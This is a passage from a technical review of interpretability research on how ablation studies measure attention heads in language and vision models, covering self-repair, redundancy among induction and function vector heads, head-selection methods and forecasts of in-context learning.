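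Ye calls components that rank much higher by gradient than by ablation "Gradient Bloats". In the sorting models, ablating one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of a model's bloats together reduced it by 43.8. Each sorting model had about 3.5 such heads, so adding up the separate losses would predict a loss of around 11 points, and the joint loss was about four times that. Ye gives the ratio as 14, but that figure compares the loss from the whole group with the loss from one member. In one model, ablating the heads one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero. The gradient ranking of these components was arguably more accurate than the name "Gradient Bloats" implies.

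Accuracy can also exaggerate an interaction. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0 logit and three independent components each add 0.4 to that lead. Removing any one or two leaves the answer correct, but removing all three makes it wrong, even though no component compensates for the loss of another. Logit differences avoid this problem because they also show the smaller losses.

Another possibility is that any disturbance of the same size would do as much damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests this in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along a sequence differently. Mean ablation adds a vector to the residual stream equal to the block's average output minus its real output. The control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled. For example, (0.3, −0.1, 0) might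 become (−0.1, 0, 0.3), which has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed.

For single blocks in the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled control did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablation. Averaged over 12 blocks and 50,000 images, the difference was 0.016 percentage points, compared with an average loss of 0.34 points. The largest loss from ablating a block was 1.13 points, and the control for that block caused a loss of 1.29. Ranking blocks by single ablation would therefore mostly show where the model is sensitive to disturbance. The differences between control and ablation were larger in two attention-only image models.

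Removing groups gave a different result. For this comparison, the control applied the same shuffle to all the blocks within a stage of the model, so that vectors pointing in similar directions still did so afterward:

| Blocks removed together | Loss in accuracy (points) | Loss ÷ sum of single losses | Same ratio for the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 3.90 | 3.67 | 1.62 |
| Six attention blocks | 20.58 | 6.96 | 2.52 |

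Removing the blocks together causes a loss that exceeds the sum of their individual losses by much more than in the control, so the blocks jointly contribute something that single ablations miss. But the control's joint loss also exceeds the sum of its individual losses, so a ratio of joint loss to summed loss above one is not enough to establish redundancy. For the pairs of neighboring attention blocks that interacted most strongly, the control reproduced most of the excess.

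Name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small write similar information, so some of the excess in the factor of 1.9 could come from removing several aligned outputs at once. Gong and colleagues found that random groups with the same number of heads had roughly additive effects, but those groups were not matched for the size or alignment of their outputs. The freezing test is better evidence of repair because it leaves the damage to the name movers unchanged and blocks only the response.

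## Induction heads, function vector heads and the size of in-context learning

Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from components that copy names or complete facts. It is less clear whether the heads behind in-context learning behave the same way. Rushing and Nanda reported anecdotally, without measurements, that induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. If they are right, researchers could measure how much in-context learning depends on induction heads by ablating them. Several groups have tried this and got widely different results, largely because they removed different heads and measured in-context learning in different ways.

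### Induction heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues ablated single attention heads more than 50,000 times, all in small models. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Once induction heads had formed, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability there, as a geometric average.

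Their main ablation blocks one route for self-repair. It takes two runs:

1. Run the model normally and store where every head attends.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all heads to attend where they did in the first run.

Backup name movers compensate for a loss by attending more to the right name, and copy suppression heads do so by attending to it less, so neither can compensate when attention is fixed. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether other heads would compensate. The method also understates the importance of the heads that record, at each token, which token came before it. Induction heads need this information to attend to the right place, but the second run keeps their attention correct without it.

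In the small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues were less sure about models with MLP layers, because an MLP layer might normally use two heads but still work reasonably well with only one. They had no ablations for large models.

Ablating most of the other heads increased the measured in-context learning. This can happen because the measure is a difference between two losses. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. Removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction might raise the two losses to 3.4 and 2.8. The model would be worse at both positions, but the difference would grow to 0.6 because at the 500th token the model has more earlier text, which can make up for some of the lost knowledge.

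In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) directly studied redundancy among induction heads. They trained a two-layer model without MLP layers on prompts that show two characters, each with a label, and then show one of the characters again. The labels are random in each prompt, so the model has to get the repeated character's label from the context. The model reached 99.99% accuracy, and all eight heads in its second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree.

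Removing any one of these heads except the strongest had almost no effect, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. When Singh and colleagues removed all the second-layer heads but one, the strongest head alone reached about 98%, and several of the others also did well alone, although someone who had only ablated heads one at a time would have concluded that nearly all of them were useless.

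The eight heads are all in the last layer, so none of them can change its output when another is removed. A simpler explanation than self-repair is that their contributions add up to more than the task requires, so the model can lose one without making more mistakes. The result resembles self-repair, and Singh and colleagues compare it to the redundancy that McGrath and colleagues found between layers.

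### Learning from examples in larger models

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested two larger models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. In one task, letter sequences with a repeating pattern, such as "X H X H", are labelled "Foo" and random sequences are labelled "Bar". In another, the labels distinguish pairs of a fruit and an animal, such as "grape shark", from pairs of furniture and a profession, such as "couch soldier". Without examples, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

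They ranked the heads by how strongly each showed the induction pattern of attention on repeated random tokens, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. In Llama, 1% is about ten heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. These are Llama's accuracies:

| Task | Examples in prompt | Full model | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
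|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter patterns | 5 | 67.3% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 62.6% |
| Letter patterns | 10 | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs | 5 | 83.1% | 72.1% | 51.6% | 78.8% |
| Word pairs | 10 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Removing about 30 heads brought accuracy on the letter task close to guessing, so later components did not repair most of the damage there. But the size of each drop would have been hard to predict. With ten examples, removing the first ten heads lowered accuracy by 31.6 points on the letter task and only 3.2 on the word task. Removing about 20 more lowered accuracy on the word task by another 26.8 points.

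When the number of examples rose from five to ten, the accuracy lost by removing the top 1% of heads rose from 5.4 points to 31.6 on letters but fell from 11.0 to 3.2 on words. The accuracy scale explains part of this difference. With five examples on letters, the model was only 17 points above guessing, which limited how far its accuracy could fall. With ten examples on words, the correct answers may have scored so far above the alternatives that removing the heads changed few of the model's answers.

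Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This usually did about as much damage as ablation or somewhat less in Llama, but often did more in InternLM2. For example, with ten letter-based examples and 3% of heads affected, InternLM2's accuracy fell to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% for ablation. This is possibly because a head attending to the wrong place still produces output, which can disrupt later components more than an average output would.

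In the experiments on ordinary language tasks, the benefit of in-context learning was the gain in accuracy from ten examples over none. Removing the top 1% of induction heads in Llama reduced this benefit by 63.8% when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task the benefit fell by 113%, so the examples now made the model slightly less accurate.

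### Separating induction heads from function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that ablations like these make induction heads seem responsible for effects that function vector heads produce. They compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

To score a head as a function vector head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then inserted the head's average output from correct prompts:

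function vector score = probability of the right answer with the inserted output − probability without it

The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads also removes some function vector heads.

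Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed up to 20% of heads in order of one score, while keeping the top 2% by the other. They measured accuracy with ten examples, averaged over 19 language tasks, and the difference in loss between early and late tokens, which Olsson and colleagues also used.

| Measure | Remove induction heads, keep top function vector heads | Remove function vector heads, keep top induction heads |
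|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ten examples, models above 1 billion parameters | About the same effect as random heads | Much larger fall |
| Loss difference, models above 345 million parameters | Larger effect | Smaller effect |

Function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning a task from examples. The two kinds had similar effects on accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, but the advantage of function vector heads grew in larger models. Induction heads mattered more for predicting late tokens better than early ones, as measured by the difference in loss, though this advantage shrank as models grew.

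One reason for caution about the accuracy result is that the two scores measure different things. The induction score measures only where a head attends on random text, while the function vector score measures how much a head's output helps the right answer on tasks with examples. We would therefore expect heads chosen by the function vector score to matter more on such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for choosing and testing heads, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks but does not remove this advantage.

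The other reason is possible self-repair. Induction heads tend to be in slightly earlier layers than function vector heads. If a later function vector head contributes more when an induction head is removed, keeping the function vector heads would hide the loss. A result of "about the same effect as random heads" could therefore mean either that the induction heads contribute little or that other heads replace them. The experiments did not distinguish between these possibilities.

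### Choosing heads by attention or by output

The choice of heads can determine whether an ablation destroys a behavior or barely affects it. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) showed this in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* for questions about a fact placed in a long text. The answer depends on the fact's meaning and doesn't have to repeat its wording. When the answer is "Yuki", for example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write in the direction that raises the logit of "Yuki".

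Earlier methods look for heads that attend to the same token the model then outputs, so they miss heads of this kind. The new method, called LOCOS, calculates a head's direct effect on the answer separately for each position in the text:

contribution from a position = attention to that position × effect on the answer's logit per unit of attention

A head's score is the total contribution from the fact's positions, minus the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the other text. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, one head puts 0.30 of its attention on the fact but contributes almost nothing to the answer, while another puts 0.08 on it and contributes 1.3.

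They then ablated 50 heads in Qwen3 8B and scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the right answer from 0 to 1:

| Basis for choosing the 50 heads | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Attention to the copied token | 0.292 |
| Attention to the fact compared with other text | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Removing random heads never brought the score below 0.358. A researcher who removed 50 heads chosen by the older method would have concluded that the model loses about a quarter of its ability, while LOCOS heads account for all of it. The third row shows that a good part of the improvement comes from comparing the fact with the rest of the text rather than from measuring what the head writes. In Gemma 3 27B, choosing heads by attention with this comparison worked better than LOCOS. Removing 20 heads reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369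 for LOCOS.

The heads seem to be used specifically for drawing on the prompt, since removing them left arithmetic and the recall of memorized facts near normal. In Qwen3 8B, removing them also reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that require combining information from several paragraphs.

LOCOS could not have predicted these losses. It ranks heads by direct effect, and its top ten in Qwen3 8B shared only two heads with the top ten from activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore describe the selected heads as important collectively, but not necessarily individually. Removing the top five lowered the score only to 0.321. Unlike most ablations, theirs replaced each head's query with an average instead of replacing its output. The head still writes to the residual stream, but where it attends no longer depends on the question.

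### Are induction heads repaired?

Gong and colleagues searched for heads that back up induction heads in eight models other than GPT-2. They used CoAx, a co-ablation method that ranks heads by how much more their removal matters once a primary set is gone. In each model, the primary set was the four strongest induction heads. They removed these together with the ten heads that CoAx ranked highest, then measured how much the log-probability of the correct token fell on repeated random sequences.

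The table gives this fall as a multiple of the fall from removing the primary set and ten random heads. It also shows the result when GradDrop chose the ten heads and when they were the next-strongest induction heads.

| Model | CoAx | GradDrop | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.57 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.98 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
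| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

In every model, heads outside the top four clearly matter for induction. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because measuring self-repair requires the heads' direct effects. Gong and colleagues did not report those here, so we can't tell from their results what share of the ablated heads' direct effect the model restored. Ablating heads together can also cause a large loss without any self-repair, as it would in the model Singh and colleagues trained.

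GradDrop's results are also hard to reconcile with fully dormant backups. GradDrop scores heads in the intact model, where a fully dormant backup has a gradient of zero. Yet averaged over model families, it did slightly better than CoAx (6.86 against 6.70). Many of the heads that matter after the top four are removed were therefore probably already contributing, or at least detectable, in the intact model.

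*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much of GPT-2 small's induction ability survives the loss of the known induction heads. Replacing the outputs of the five known heads with averages removed 60.8% of that ability. The paper also uses the weights alone to sort the model's heads into communities, one of which contains the induction heads. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in that community removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads from the same layers.

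The paper describes the other 25 heads as redundant, with almost no effect when removed one at a time. If they had fully compensated for the loss of the five, removing the five would have had no effect. The remaining 39.2% could come from heads that responded to the loss or from heads that had always contributed that much. Freezing the other 25, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup name movers, could distinguish between these possibilities.

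The best-supported answer for now is that other heads partly cover for missing induction heads, but the share due to self-repair is unknown.

### Heads whose role depends on other heads

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found that the same head can help or hurt a task depending on which other heads are active. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjusted all the gates together to make the right answers as probable as possible, keeping the model's weights fixed.

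A gate near 1 is hard to interpret, because the head could be important or simply harmless. They therefore continued the fit in two ways, with a slight push toward keeping heads in one and toward removing them in the other:

| Gate with a push to keep heads | Gate with a push to remove heads | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating |
| Low | Low | Interfering |
| High | Low | Irrelevant |

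They repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds. On a set of grammar tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating in at least one repetition, but only 1.4% were in all ten. Similarly, 59.2% were interfering in at least one repetition and 0.0% in all ten. The two "at least one" figures add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of heads received both labels. The labels were more consistent on mathematics, where 25.3% of heads were facilitating in all ten repetitions.

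Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. If a fit turns off one head, another can become necessary, as in an OR gate. Some of the variation between fits may come from the fitting procedure. Even so, describing one sufficient set would not be enough to predict the effect of removing it. Using a variant of the method, they also distinguished the heads needed to follow instructions from those needed to learn from examples, and they could suppress one ability without disrupting the other.

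Interfering heads may include some that cancel function vectors. For example, a head that writes against the function vector for "give the opposite" would make antonyms less likely, so closing its gate would help the model produce them. But a head that promotes an unrelated wrong answer would also be labelled interfering, so the label alone doesn't show that a head cancels a function vector.

The function vector score could help find heads that cancel the effect of function vector heads. A canceling head's average output should lower the probability of the right answer, which would give the head a negative score. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads from the top of the ranking, so their experiments do not show what heads at the bottom do. A direct test would be to remove the function vector heads and check whether the suspected head then opposes the right answer less, as McDougall and colleagues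 did with name movers and copy suppression heads. It is plausible that some heads would behave this way, because anti-induction heads lower the probability of the token that induction heads promote.

### Forecasting the size of the effect

Suppose that ten heads each raise the right answer by 0.3 logits when the prompt contains examples of a task. Their direct effects add up to 3.0, so with no repair we would expect removing all ten to cost 3.0 logits. If later components restore 70% of this, the rough average for the middle layers of Chinchilla 7B, the loss is only 0.9. For an answer that leads by 2.0 logits, the first forecast is that the model will now get it wrong, and the second is that it will still be right by 1.1. (These numbers are invented, and the 70% comes from whole layers completing facts, not from induction or function vector heads.)

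The same loss of 0.9 can come from dormant backups or from active suppressors, but these have different consequences for the intact model. The table shows how much the examples add to the right answer's lead in each case:

| Source of repair | Ten heads | Later components, intact model | Total, intact model | Total after removing the ten heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
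| Dormant backups | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Active suppressors | 3.0 | −2.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the backups are dormant, adding up the direct effects gives the right size for the behavior in the intact model and fails only when someone edits the model. With active suppressors, the sum is wrong even for the intact model, because the examples add only 0.9 logits there. This is an inference from the mechanisms, and none of the studies above tested it on in-context learning.

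The difference matters when forecasting what happens as a user adds examples to a prompt, which involves no ablation. Suppose the ten heads' combined direct effect grows from 1.0 to 3.0 as examples are added. The total depends on what the later components do:

| Direct effect of the ten heads | Total with dormant backups | Total if suppressors subtract 70% | Total if suppressors subtract 70% of anything above 1.0 |
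|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Proportional suppression is easy to allow for, because one measurement with a few examples shows that 30% gets through, but suppression with a threshold is harder. Someone who tested only the shortest prompt would find no suppression and predict a total of 3.0 for the longest prompt, when the real total is 1.6. Ahmad and colleagues found nearly proportional responses, but only for judgments of truth and within a limited range.

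The contrast is also less sharp for real backups, which usually contribute somewhat even when nothing is ablated. A backup that contributes more when the main heads' signal is weak might already be active in a prompt with few examples, then contribute less as examples are added. Extra examples would then help the intact model less than expected from the growth in the main heads' output.

None of these studies predicted the size of in-context learning from a circuit before measuring it. The closest is an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues predicted whether and roughly when in-context learning would suddenly improve. One-layer models normally lack this improvement and cannot form induction heads, which rely on a head in an earlier layer. The researchers changed the architecture so that each head could combine information from a token and its predecessor. If induction heads drive in-context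 learning, one-layer models should then show the improvement, and deeper models might show it earlier. Both predictions were correct.

Olsson and colleagues also argued from the weights that induction heads should improve the prediction of late tokens, but noted that this argument does not show what fraction of in-context learning the heads provide. The size of in-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, was about 0.4 in everything from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters, and they could not explain why. Anyone who had measured it in a few small models could have forecast it well for the largest one without knowing anything about the heads.
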